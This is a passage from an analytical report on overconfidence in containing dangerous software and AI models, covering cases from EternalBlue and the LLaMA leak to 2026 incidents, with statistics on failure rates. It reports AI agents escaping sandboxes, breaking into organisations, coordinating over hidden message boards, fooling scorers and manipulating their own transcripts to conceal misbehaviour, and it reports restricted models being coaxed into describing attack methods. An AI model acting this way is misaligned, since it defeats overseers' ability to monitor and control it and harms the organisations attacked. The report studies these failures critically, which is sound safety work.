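One of them did describe a fear that a target might notice EternalBlue and turn it against the Defense Department. Any secret tool carries this risk, as Stuxnet did, because each use may leave a copy in somebody else's hands. An unused tool is easier to keep secret, but it gathers no intelligence.

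In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. The public doesn't know how the group got them. Unnamed former officials told the *Washington Post* that the tools were identical to some that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken, but this doesn't show that he gave them to the group.

After learning of the theft, the NSA warned Microsoft, which issued a patch in March 2017. Goodin recounts in *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft* that the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month after the patch, and that attackers used a modified version a month later in WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom. WannaCry disrupted British hospitals and Russia's Interior Ministry, and SC Magazine reported that it affected more than 300,000 computers.

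In June 2017 a second worm, NotPetya, used EternalBlue. It began in Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and destroyed data while appearing to be ransomware. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The White House estimated the damage at about $10 billion, but the leaked tool caused only part of it, because NotPetya also used stolen passwords to reach computers that had been patched against EternalBlue.

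Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of EternalBlue to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. The comparison is too mild in one way, because a thief can copy a hacking tool and leave the original in place, so its owner is less likely to notice the theft than the owner of a missile. But a patch can make a stolen hacking tool useless, and nothing similar exists for missiles.

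The patch protected only the computers that had it installed. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the *Post* that the NSA had identified the risk and reported it to Microsoft, but no senior official had warned the public how serious it was.

It is unclear whether the NSA was overconfident, because the reported worries were mostly about how bad a leak would be, and little can be inferred from them about how likely anyone thought it was. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director who spoke on the record, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament". Someone who holds that view could keep EternalBlue while fully expecting that it might leak one day. In that case the NSA knowingly put other people's computers at risk without their consent.

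However, in 2013 the contractor Edward Snowden took an enormous number of secret documents from the NSA. After that, the agency knew that one insider could steal in bulk. Its former director Keith Alexander later said, without discussing any particular tool, "You had somebody stealing you blind." Unless the agency had greatly improved its internal security, it was probably overconfident to keep relying on secrecy for a tool this dangerous. The officials warned Microsoft only after the tool was stolen, which supports this reading. An unnamed former official said the intelligence value of the tools had by then "degraded".

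### The LLaMA leak

Meta, the owner of Facebook, announced its language model LLaMA on 24 February 2023. The model came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights). Meta gave approved researchers the weights themselves. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta considered applications case by case from people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories, and the licence prohibited commercial use. Meta said it chose this licence to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

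On 3 March somebody on the message board 4chan posted a link to a downloadable copy of Meta's AI language model. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* reports that an engineer compared the leaked files with Meta's and found that they matched.

Meta said that some people had tried to get around the approval process, but it stood by its release strategy. It also filed copyright complaints to have copies taken down. Such complaints can get a file removed from a website, but not from the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

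In a June letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley called the leak regrettable but predictable and complained that Meta appeared not to have done any meaningful risk assessment (Hawley and Blumenthal, 2023). They asked how many researchers the company had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering access through its servers instead.

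The senators were probably right that the leak was predictable, though they said so three months after it happened. Vetting makes each recipient less likely to pass a copy on, but each one still adds some risk, and these small risks can add up to a large one, as with OpenAI's thousands of agents. Meta also had the recent example of Stable Diffusion.

Meta was overconfident if it expected the licence to keep LLaMA among approved researchers, but it may not have cared very much whether the model spread. In July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, whose weights almost anybody could download after accepting a licence, including for commercial use. It's hard to believe that Meta thought LLaMA was dangerous in February and then published a better model in July, though the leaked model's popularity with independent developers may have influenced the change.

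Some people expected the leak to do a lot of damage. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told people to get ready for "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". After three months, the senators could name only two problems. People had used LLaMA to write profiles and automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and researchers at Stanford University had taken down Alpaca, a chatbot built from LLaMA, after it gave false and troubling answers. Alpaca is a poor example of harm from the leak, because university researchers were among the people Meta meant the model for.

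Investigators do not seem to have traced any well-documented case of serious harm to the leaked copy. One reason may be that LLaMA was difficult to use, since it was not a finished chatbot and most people did not own the hardware to run the largest version. Another may be that a phishing email does not show which model wrote it, so some harm from the leak could have gone unnoticed. After July, criminals could have used Llama 2 instead, which limits how much extra harm the leak could have done.

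Within days of the LLaMA leak, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan wrote that people had predicted a wave of malicious use of language models, but no cases had been documented. This was useful evidence about earlier models, but it was too early to judge LLaMA.

### GPT-2 and the charge of exaggeration

OpenAI had been far more cautious four years earlier with GPT-2, a much weaker model. When it announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only a small version with 124 million parameters and withheld the full version with 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the process, explains that the company feared people would use the model to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media.

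Critics thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. OpenAI then released versions with 355 million parameters in May and 774 million in August, and the full model in November. The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019) quoted the company's finding of "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

The restriction on GPT-2 had weakened before OpenAI released the full model. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, several researchers who tried to replicate GPT-2 during 2019 fully or partly succeeded. One of them announced that he would publish his copy in defiance of OpenAI. The company did not claim that its restriction could prevent this. When it released the full model, it acknowledged that determined people could replicate language models without its help, and that it could not be aware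 of every threat.

OpenAI also explained why releasing the last version, the full model, added little risk. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of its text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the May version. Anyone who wanted to write convincing fake news could already get nearly the same result with the August version. Another group showed that misuse was possible by training versions of GPT-2 to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism.

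The lack of observed misuse does not show that the caution was a mistake. Until November, OpenAI had released only the smaller versions, and their use could not reveal what people would have done with the full model. Misuse was also hard to detect. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too unreliable to use alone.

Even perfect information about what happened would not be enough to judge a precaution, because a precaution can be sensible when the harm it guards against is unlikely. Suppose that a model has a one in five chance of causing serious harm if its developer releases it at once. If the developer waits, there is a four in five chance that immediate release would have caused no serious harm, and the developer will look foolish. Whether waiting was right depends on the size of the possible harm, the drawbacks of the delay and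 what the developer knew when it decided.

The months after November 2019 are better evidence about the danger, because everyone then had access to the full model. Even then, people could trace no wave of serious harm to GPT-2, so the more alarming predictions about this model were probably wrong. I still think the delay was defensible. Researchers went nine months without the full version of a model that was soon out of date, when nobody knew how people would use such systems. The main harm may have been to the credibility of later warnings.

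### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that had recently escaped an isolated system when a researcher challenged it to. Anthropic decided against a general release because it considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Instead, it offered the model to about 40 companies through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could strengthen their security before access widened.

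Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". OpenAI had faced much the same charge over GPT-2, but the evidence of danger was much stronger for Mythos. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that Anthropic had used the model to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and that Mozilla had used it to find and fix 271 flaws in the Firefox browser.

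However, some of the fear was misplaced. In June, a claim spread online that Mythos had breached the NSA's classified systems. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, a senator had been describing an authorised test. He had heard about the results from a general, and the NSA had published nothing about them.

Anthropic limited who could use Mythos, but on 21 April Bloomberg News reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model without authorization since the day it was announced. Bloomberg relied on documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter (Reuters, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026). The group reportedly combined a contractor's access with information from an earlier data leak at Mercor, an AI training company.

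Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier. It had found no evidence that the activity went beyond its suppliers or affected its own systems, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model*. It does not seem to have published the outcome.

The known consequences were slight. The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* says the group used Mythos for harmless tasks such as building simple websites. Bloomberg's source also claimed that the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models, but Anthropic has not confirmed this.

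David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, said that the leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the chosen companies probably had access. Meta had the same problem with LLaMA. Lindner also said that China must already have got in too, but that is a guess. If hobbyists could get in, a foreign intelligence service probably could have as well, but this doesn't show that one did.

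If Bloomberg's account is right, the leak at Mercor had already exposed some of Anthropic's practices, which was a more specific warning than the number of users. Anthropic could have assumed that outsiders knew these practices and changed them before the launch. The company was overconfident if it expected the model to stay within the chosen group, but less so if it only wanted to delay wide access while defenders repaired their software. A few hobbyists building websites did not defeat that second aim.

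By late May, Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for foreign nationals, reportedly after Amazon researchers got a Mythos-class model to describe restricted attack methods. Anthropic shut off most access within hours. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including Cisco and the security company Dragos, kept the preview, while the European Union's cybersecurity agency lost it. Meta could not have withdrawn access to LLaMA in this way. But the order also took the model away from defenders, the people it had been shared to help.

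Anthropic's model weights appear to have stayed with the company. In October, outside researchers at Cathedral used an AI agent to find a way into some of Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours, according to AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026). Anthropic traced the weakness to another company's business software and closed off access the same day. It said nobody had reached its source code, customers' conversations or model weights, as Sabah's *Yapay zeka devi Anthropic, başka bir yapay zeka tarafından hacklendi!* (2026) also reports. This suggests that Anthropic protects its weights better than its business records, but the evidence is the company's own statement.

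### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company had rated the model's hacking ability "Critical", meaning it can, under the right conditions, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that access went first to vetted organisations in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. Paying customers complained about the wait, and Altman apologised within hours for a messy rollout.

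OpenAI limited both who could use Astra and what it would do. The version for the general public refuses advanced hacking requests, so a person who wants the full abilities has to get into the restricted programme or trick the public version. Tricking the public version doesn't require a stolen password, and the Amazon researchers' result with Anthropic's model suggests it may be easier.

As of early November, no major report seems to have described outsiders gaining access to Astra's restricted features. This is mildly reassuring, but two months is a short time, and anyone who gets in has good reason to keep quiet. The public learned about the Mythos group only because somebody talked to Bloomberg.

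On 5 November OpenAI introduced *GPT-6 Cyber*, a more specialised model for approved users. It went first to a limited number of customers, but thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak as a whole, and some of them will probably lose or share a password. OpenAI has added stricter identity checks and more monitoring, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). These measures make more sense than trusting every approved user, because they can make a breach both less likely and shorter.

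Some security researchers object that the limits hurt defenders, since attackers can use models with openly published weights and remove the safeguards. The strength of this objection depends on how good those models are. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* reports an estimate by Russian researchers that open models catch up with closed ones on hacking tasks after 5 to 13 months. The researchers also examined the leaked code of a supposed "hacker AI" that about 200 people had paid for, and found an ordinary open model that its sellers had instructed to pose as an unrestricted one.

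If the estimate is roughly right, restricting a model like Astra gives defenders five months to a year before attackers have something similar, even if nobody breaks the restriction. Defenders could find and repair many flaws in that time, but users must also install the patches, and WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft issued a patch for the flaw it exploited.

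## Whether overconfidence recurs, counting successes as well as failures

The Hugging Face breach, the Therac-25 overdoses and the Morris worm all led to long investigations. A sandbox that works leaves almost no record, because nobody investigates when nothing goes wrong. Anyone who collects cases of containment will therefore collect mostly failures, however reliable containment really is.

This distortion can be large. Suppose 1,000 teams each run a sandbox for a year, and ten of the sandboxes fail. Investigators publish accounts of eight of the failures. Of the 990 sandboxes that held, four get a published account, perhaps because their designs were unusual. A historian working from these 12 accounts might conclude that two-thirds of sandboxes fail, when the true figure is 1%.

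After a failure, investigators search old emails and often find one that predicted it. They rarely search the emails of teams whose sandboxes held, which may contain just as many warnings. Finding a warning before nearly every failure therefore doesn't show that systems with warnings fail more often than systems without them.

Some failures go unnoticed, which biases the count in the other direction. Two of the organisations that Claude models broke into in 2026 had detected nothing, and without Anthropic's review those exercises might still look like successes. AI incident databases rely on voluntary reports and usually leave out sensitive records, such as an agent's reasoning. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that AI companies log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review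 investigations of the worst ones. This would expose more hidden failures, but an incident log would still omit runs in which nothing happened.

### Ray's Tierra

Thomas Ray, the biologist behind the Tierra project, wanted to make computer programs evolve by letting them copy themselves and compete for memory and processor time while random errors changed their code. Levy (1992) writes in *Artificial life* that Ray first meant to run them on an isolated personal computer labelled "containment facility", with metal bars over the disk drive and the serial port. Someone could still have carried a program to another machine through negligence or sabotage. Natural selection would then have favoured the copies that were hardest to eradicate.

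In October 1989, almost a year after the Morris worm, Ray visited a group of artificial life researchers in New Mexico. According to Levy, two of them, Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer, suggested that he simulate an imaginary computer and run the programs on it. Ray took the advice before his first experiment.

In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) emphasises a different objection raised during the same visit. Most of the group doubted that his programs could evolve at all, because almost any random change to ordinary machine code breaks it. Ray (1991) discusses both concerns in his first paper on the project, *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*. He calls the threat of evolving viruses the most urgent reason to use a virtual computer, but adds that the fragility of ordinary code might make this threat moot.

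Ray argued that Tierra's programs could not spread because no real processor used their 32-instruction machine language. The computer ran Ray's simulator, which read each Tierran instruction and carried out the corresponding step within a reserved block of memory. Another machine could store a copy of a Tierran program but not run it. Ray compared the programs to text files from a word processor.

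Ray's argument did not depend on predicting what the programs would do, and he would have predicted badly. On 3 January 1990 he started Tierra with a single program of 80 instructions, expecting to spend years on the design before anything interesting evolved. In Tierra, no program could overwrite another's code, but any program could read and run it. Parasites of 45 instructions soon evolved, which reproduced by running their neighbours' copying code. Some neighbours evolved resistance, and new parasites evolved ways around it.

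Ray later tried to stop the evolution by switching off mutation, but the programs kept evolving because they had begun to mix their code in their offspring. "I was no longer in control," he wrote. He had lost control of what happened inside Tierra, but the programs were still confined to it because the simulator itself did not evolve.

Tierra's containment depended on its simulator having no serious flaws. A bug might have let a program write outside the reserved memory, much as the flaws Ormandy found in 2007 could have let programs escape commercial virtual machines. Tierra gave its programs far less to exploit than those products did, but nobody had proved the simulator correct. Ray (1996) therefore went too far in writing that the virtual system provided "absolute security".

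Ray's comparison of Tierra with ordinary data was also weaker than it looked. *Containment* (Ray, 1995) proposed running a version of Tierra across many networked computers and compared it to email, whose messages Ray thought harmless because they were just data. But data is harmless only if no program treats it as instructions. The Christmas greeting that clogged IBM's network in 1987 had travelled by email, and in 1995 a virus called Concept began to spread inside word-processor documents. Tierra was safer than email because only the simulator would interpret its creatures.

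Ray's precautions were stricter than his wording suggested. He planned hard limits on how much each creature could send over the network, and Sun Microsystems hired the security expert Tsutomu Shimomura to review the project. In *Living Together*, Ray (1995) also argued that people should always confine evolving programs until they understand what the programs could do, and should restrict the devices connected to them.

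Nobody seems to have reported an escape from Tierra. But this success is limited evidence for containment, because the programs might not have survived outside. Ray thought that ordinary machine languages were probably too brittle to support evolution, though he conceded that this was untested.

Tierra also largely avoided the conflict between isolation and usefulness that Chalmers described. The special language that confined the programs also let them evolve, so Ray had little reason to relax the isolation. The conflict is much harder to avoid for a company whose AI agents need software from the internet.

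### The seL4 proofs

In 1972 Anderson's panel asked for a security mechanism small enough for someone to prove correct. In 2009 a group in Australia completed such a proof for seL4, a general-purpose kernel, which is the most privileged part of an operating system. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, report a computer-checked proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what its specification requires. Unlike testing, the proof covers every possible input. If its assumptions hold, the kernel never crashes and nobody can take it over with a buffer overflow.

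Verifying the code also uncovered 144 defects that ordinary use had missed. Student projects and work to adapt the kernel to another processor had uncovered 16 before the verification began in earnest. Many of the 144 were simple typing errors, but a lot of the defects could have crashed the kernel or created security holes.

Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, including the development of new tools. Klein and colleagues expected a similar proof for another kernel to take about six.

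The 2009 proof did not by itself guarantee isolation, since a kernel can follow a specification that lets programs read each other's secrets. Later proofs showed that, in certain configurations, seL4 stops programs from changing data without authorisation, interfering with each other's access to resources or learning each other's information. For some processors, the proofs also cover the compiled machine code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler, which Karger and Schell had identified as a place to hide a trap door.

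seL4's developers say that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code since 2009, despite ongoing testing and use, while they have found small defects in every class of unverified code in the kernel. They have an interest in reporting this, but the contrast is still good evidence, because the unverified parts belong to the same kernel and have also had years of testing.

The remaining risk is mostly in the assumptions. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them, including:

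- The hardware works as the proof's model of it predicts, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code (on Arm processors) and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.
- Devices that can write directly to memory are absent or behave properly.

Whoever sets up the system must also configure it correctly. The kernel can't isolate two programs if each has permission to overwrite the other, and it could not have blocked a connection that the configuration of Anthropic's exercises allowed.

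The confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, such as Lampson's example of a program that signals by keeping a disc busy. Sison (2026) describes tests of several processors that offered no way to clear some internal state between programs, so some timing channels could not be closed. OpenAI's agents used a similar channel in the October tests.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested this approach on a helicopter called Little Bird. Professional attackers started with access to one partition of its computer and tried to break out. They failed, and failed again while two test pilots were flying the helicopter. Cofer (2018) writes that the attackers had the design documents, source code and finished programs. Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies here too, but the failed attacks are more convincing alongside a proof than they would be alone.

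The seL4 group has generally been careful about its claims. Klein and colleagues wrote that "Verification can never be absolute", and Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that inappropriate claims could have serious consequences in real systems. But AECL's 1983 analysis of the Therac-25 shows that stating assumptions isn't enough; somebody also has to check whether they are true.

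### Fifteen cases compared

The table compares the better-documented cases, including those in which containment held. A warning is "general" if it concerned the type of risk and "specific" if it concerned the particular measure or system.

| Case | Explicit containment claim? | Prior warning? | Did the measure fail? | Harm | Best rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multics, 1972–74 | Yes, according to its critics | General | Yes, in an authorised test | None known | Honeywell was reluctant to pay for more work |
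| Xerox worm, late 1970s | No | The designers' own worry | The cap failed, but the stop command worked | About 100 computers to restart | A new fault that the designers had prepared for |
| NORAD, 1979 | None known | General | Yes | False warning of attack | No other computer for tests |
| Therac-25, 1983–87 | Yes, with numbers | Specific, from 1985 | Yes | Six massive overdoses, some fatal | Saving money on hardware |
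| Morris worm, 1988 | No, only implied | General | Yes | Probably a few thousand infected computers | Recklessness |
| Tierra, from 1990 | Yes | Specific, and Ray acted on it | No failure known | None known | The programs might not have survived outside |
| Java in browsers, 1995–2018 | Yes | Specific, from 1996 | Yes, repeatedly | Attacks on users, total unknown | Sun thought the benefits worth the risk |
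| seL4, from 2009 | Yes, with stated assumptions | The developers' own list of gaps | Not in verified code, according to the developers | None known | Attackers may have chosen easier targets |
| Stuxnet, 2010 | None known | Unknown | The limit on spreading failed, but the target check seems to have held | Clean-up at thousands of organisations | Its makers accepted the spread |
| EternalBlue, to 2017 | Unknown | General | Yes | Part of the damage from WannaCry and NotPetya | The NSA accepted the risk |
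| GPT-2, 2019 | No | OpenAI knew that others could build it | Partly, through replication | No strong evidence of misuse | OpenAI wanted only a delay |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Partly, in the stated aim of the licence | General | Yes, within about a week | No serious harm traced | Meta did not mind the spread |
| Anthropic's exercises, 2026 | Yes, in the prompts | None known | The isolation was never in place | Break-ins at several organisations | A misunderstanding between two companies |
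| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Unknown | Reportedly specific, from the Mercor leak | Yes, according to Bloomberg | Slight, as far as anyone knows | Anthropic wanted only a delay |
| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes, in the restart | Specific, from May | Yes | Break-in and theft of private data | Executives put the release date first |

A strict count includes a case only if the developer made a containment claim that the available evidence did not support, and overconfidence explains that claim clearly better than any alternative.

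Three cases meet this strict definition: Multics, the Therac-25 and Anthropic's exercises. Four more probably involve overconfidence (NORAD, the Morris worm, EternalBlue and OpenAI's restart), but the people responsible may have understood the risk and accepted it. Java, Stuxnet, LLaMA and the restricted release of Mythos are too uncertain to classify. The Xerox worm, Tierra, GPT-2 and seL4 don't meet the definition.

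The count depends on how overconfidence is defined. If the definition also required a specific prior warning, only the Therac-25 would remain. Judging by words alone would add Tierra, because Ray claimed "absolute security", even though its containment held. However, the outside review suggests that he was less certain than he sounded.

The share of overconfident cases here, three out of fifteen, can't be generalized to all containment projects because of how the cases were chosen. Most are well known because something went wrong, while Tierra and seL4 are included as examples of success. Adding a hundred uneventful sandboxes would reduce the share to under 3%, and adding more famous accidents might raise it. The cases also vary greatly in duration, from one night at Xerox to the years the NSA kept EternalBlue.

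The recent cases are also not independent, since a few companies run similar tests on similar models, but they had different causes. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says people have lumped different failures together. OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, while tests at Anthropic and Meta had accidental connections. In Meta's case, the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

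The fifteen cases support the conclusion that clear overconfidence has occurred in at least three unrelated organisations over half a century, but we can't tell from them how common it is. To find a base rate, someone would have to list containment claims before knowing how they turned out, and then follow all of them.

### What a count of runs can support

Some developers also record uneventful runs, which makes it possible to calculate a rate. In July Anthropic reported six affected runs among 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. Treating the runs as independent would make this low rate misleadingly reassuring.

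Four of the six runs came from one exercise and had the same cause, so the 141,006 runs contained three incidents, or about one per 47,000 runs. Even if those incidents were independent, three are too few for a precise estimate. A 95% confidence interval would run from about 1 in 230,000 to 1 in 16,000.

An average over many exercises is also a poor guide to any particular one. If those four runs came from an exercise that was run ten times in all, its failure rate was 40%. An exercise with no outside connection might have a rate close to zero. Anthropic later found another incident in runs the first search had missed, which adds to the uncertainty.

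If a team has run its sandbox 1,000 times without a failure, and the runs are independent, it can rule out failure rates above about 0.3% with 95% confidence, by the same rule as for the Therac-25's hours of use. It can't rule out lower rates, and a rate of 0.3% would produce about 420 failures over 141,006 runs.

If the true failure rate were 1 in 23,500 runs, a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 96% chance of finding no failures. The team would need roughly 70,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. For a fault such as an open connection, trying to reach an outside website is a much better test than thousands of ordinary runs, because it checks for the fault directly.

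The last calculation again uses two safeguards that each fail 1 time in 100, and so would fail together 1 time in 10,000 if they were independent. If instead a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both, the chance of a shared failure is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The chance that both fail separately is about 0.009 × 0.009, or 0.000081. The total chance is about 0.00108, or 1 in 900.

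A team that assumed independence would therefore underestimate the risk by a factor of about 11. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared cause alone would still make all three fail 1 time in 1,000. If the team instead cut the fraction of failures due to the shared cause from a tenth to a hundredth, the original two safeguards would fail together only about 1 time in 5,000.

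The one-tenth figure is only an illustration, and the right figure for AI sandboxes is unknown. But the Therac-25's dose display and the monitor that accepted Mythos 5's mistaken reasoning show that shared causes of failure do occur. A developer who multiplies two safeguards' failure rates should explain why one fault could not defeat both.

### METR's count of agent incidents

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. For this work, METR collected incidents in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. By June 2026, METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 of them.

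METR chose 18 of the incidents from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that it considered cheating. It picked the ones that seemed most interesting after a quick review. It found another 24 by searching public documents with an AI agent, and companies in the assessment supplied the other two anonymously.

Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Companies that publish more incidents have more in the count, and a company that published none would have none, however badly its agents behaved. The difference therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's.

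METR (2026) scored each incident for overreach, meaning how far an agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and for deception, meaning the steps it took to avoid detection or conceal evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 placed the incidents within METR's severity tiers, although seven of the incidents involved Opus 4.7 itself. The scores are best treated as rough because the public descriptions were often very brief.

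METR's 44 incidents include agents that broke out of sandboxes, used resources they weren't meant to use, or lied about their work, so not all of them are containment failures. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, which makes the incidents more relevant to ordinary use. But it did not count the runs in which agents behaved well, so the incidents show that agents misbehave but not how often.

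METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 incidents. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from the logs, and METR concluded that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if someone had applied it.

METR warned that it could not rule out much more severe incidents that companies had failed to notice or report. The warning was justified, because Anthropic did not discover the January break-in by Claude Opus 4.6 until August.

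*Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) instead looks for incidents in publicly available information, arguing that evaluations may show behaviour that never occurs in real use. This method can find incidents that happen to ordinary users, but it is likely to miss what happens inside AI companies, which METR is better placed to see. Using both approaches would leave fewer gaps but still would not provide a count of uneventful runs.

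### What an outside investigator had expected

Overconfidence would be easier to blame on the developers if outside experts had judged the danger correctly. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, later listed five things she had been wrong about when the investigation began:

- She had imagined a few agents breaking out separately, or a test designed for several agents, rather than hundreds of isolated agents working together.
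- She had thought that reports of agents "leaving notes" might be garbled. The agents had set up several message boards.
- She had believed that they wanted to steal answers rather than to fool the scorer.
- She had not expected them to help each other at their own expense. Some agents risked failing their own tasks so that the group could learn something.
- She had not previously seen agents make sophisticated attempts to hide misbehaviour. These agents put great effort into manipulating their own transcripts.

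Most of these errors were underestimates of what the agents had done. They are more telling than a failed forecast because Cotra already knew about the attack and had read OpenAI's first account of it. OpenAI's public statements may have contributed to these errors, since they left out much of the attack's scale.

Still, this is one person's list, not a survey of experts, and a list of surprises leaves out whatever she judged correctly. Her conclusion is also much less certain than her findings. She wrote that, compared with the cheating known six months earlier, the attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Nobody can reliably measure that distance, and someone who has just underestimated an event may overcorrect.

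Other outsiders sounded less surprised. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* places the recent incidents at Level 2 on its five-level scale for loss of control, which starts at Level 0. The title is weak evidence of what anyone expected, because it was written after the incidents and may reflect hindsight bias. OpenAI's warning of December 2025 is better evidence that people had foreseen the general danger.

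The two reactions are compatible, since someone can expect a type of event and still misjudge its scale. OpenAI therefore has some excuse for not foreseeing that hundreds of isolated agents would organise an attack, but not for restarting the evaluations on 7 July.

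## Explanations of why containment is trusted too far

People who study accidents have proposed several reasons why competent organisations keep trusting safeguards that have already had problems. These explanations predict different things, so cases such as OpenAI's restart can provide evidence for or against them. They also differ on whether the people in charge understood the risk, and "overconfidence" is the wrong word if they did.

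### Anomalies that come to seem normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan set out the best-known explanation in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven crew members, after hot gas leaked through a booster joint that rubber rings were supposed to seal. Engineers first found heat damage to a ring after the second Shuttle flight, in November 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, but the engineers studied the ring, decided it had enough material to spare, and flew again. When the damage recurred, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted.

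Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She had expected to find managers breaking rules to keep to the schedule, but concluded that they had mostly followed the rules and sincerely believed the joint was an acceptable risk. She also described "structural secrecy", in which the way an organisation divides its work prevents anyone from seeing the whole pattern.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, wrote an appendix to its report. He found that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a given flight ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

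Feynman also objected to treating earlier flights as proof of safety. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one third of its radius. Tests suggested that a ring would fail only at about three times that depth, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman answered that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so the erosion showed that something was wrong.

The 24 successful flights before Challenger were weak evidence for the managers' risk estimate of 1 in 100,000. The chance of 24 flights without a loss was almost 100% if that estimate was right, but it was still 79% if the true risk was 1 in 100. The successes were therefore only about 1.3 times as likely under the managers' estimate, which is far too small a difference to justify a figure a thousand times lower. NASA eventually lost two Shuttles in 135 flights. Before the second loss, in 2003, insulating foam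 had struck Shuttles during launch for years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem.

If normalisation explains a containment failure, people should have noticed repeated anomalies, tolerated them, and gradually loosened their standards. The hospitals that used the Therac-25 fit this fairly well, because operators who saw dozens of malfunctions a day learned to press the key and carry on. The manufacturer, AECL, fits less well, because it denied that overdoses could happen rather than coming to accept them as normal.

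OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face breach also partly fits this explanation. On 27 June responders found agents misusing the package server and let the run continue. Structural secrecy describes early July well, since the leaders of the response did not know about the agents' message board. But they did not treat the takeover of the server as normal, so the restart seems to have come more from trusting a repair too much.

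The technology blogger Alderson quotes an admission by Anthropic that might describe another example. Human reviewers had dismissed some automated warnings about training environments as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer. The reviewers may have grown used to real faults, or they may have learned, correctly, that most alarms were false. If 990 of every 1,000 alarms are false, a reviewer who dismisses all of them is right 99% of the time but misses every real fault.

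### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The sociologist Charles Perrow was more pessimistic about safeguards in general. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, he classified systems by two properties. In a complex system, parts affect each other in ways the designers didn't plan and the operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, trouble spreads quickly and leaves little time to intervene. Perrow argued that a system with both properties will eventually have an accident in which several small failures combine in a way nobody foresaw. He called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

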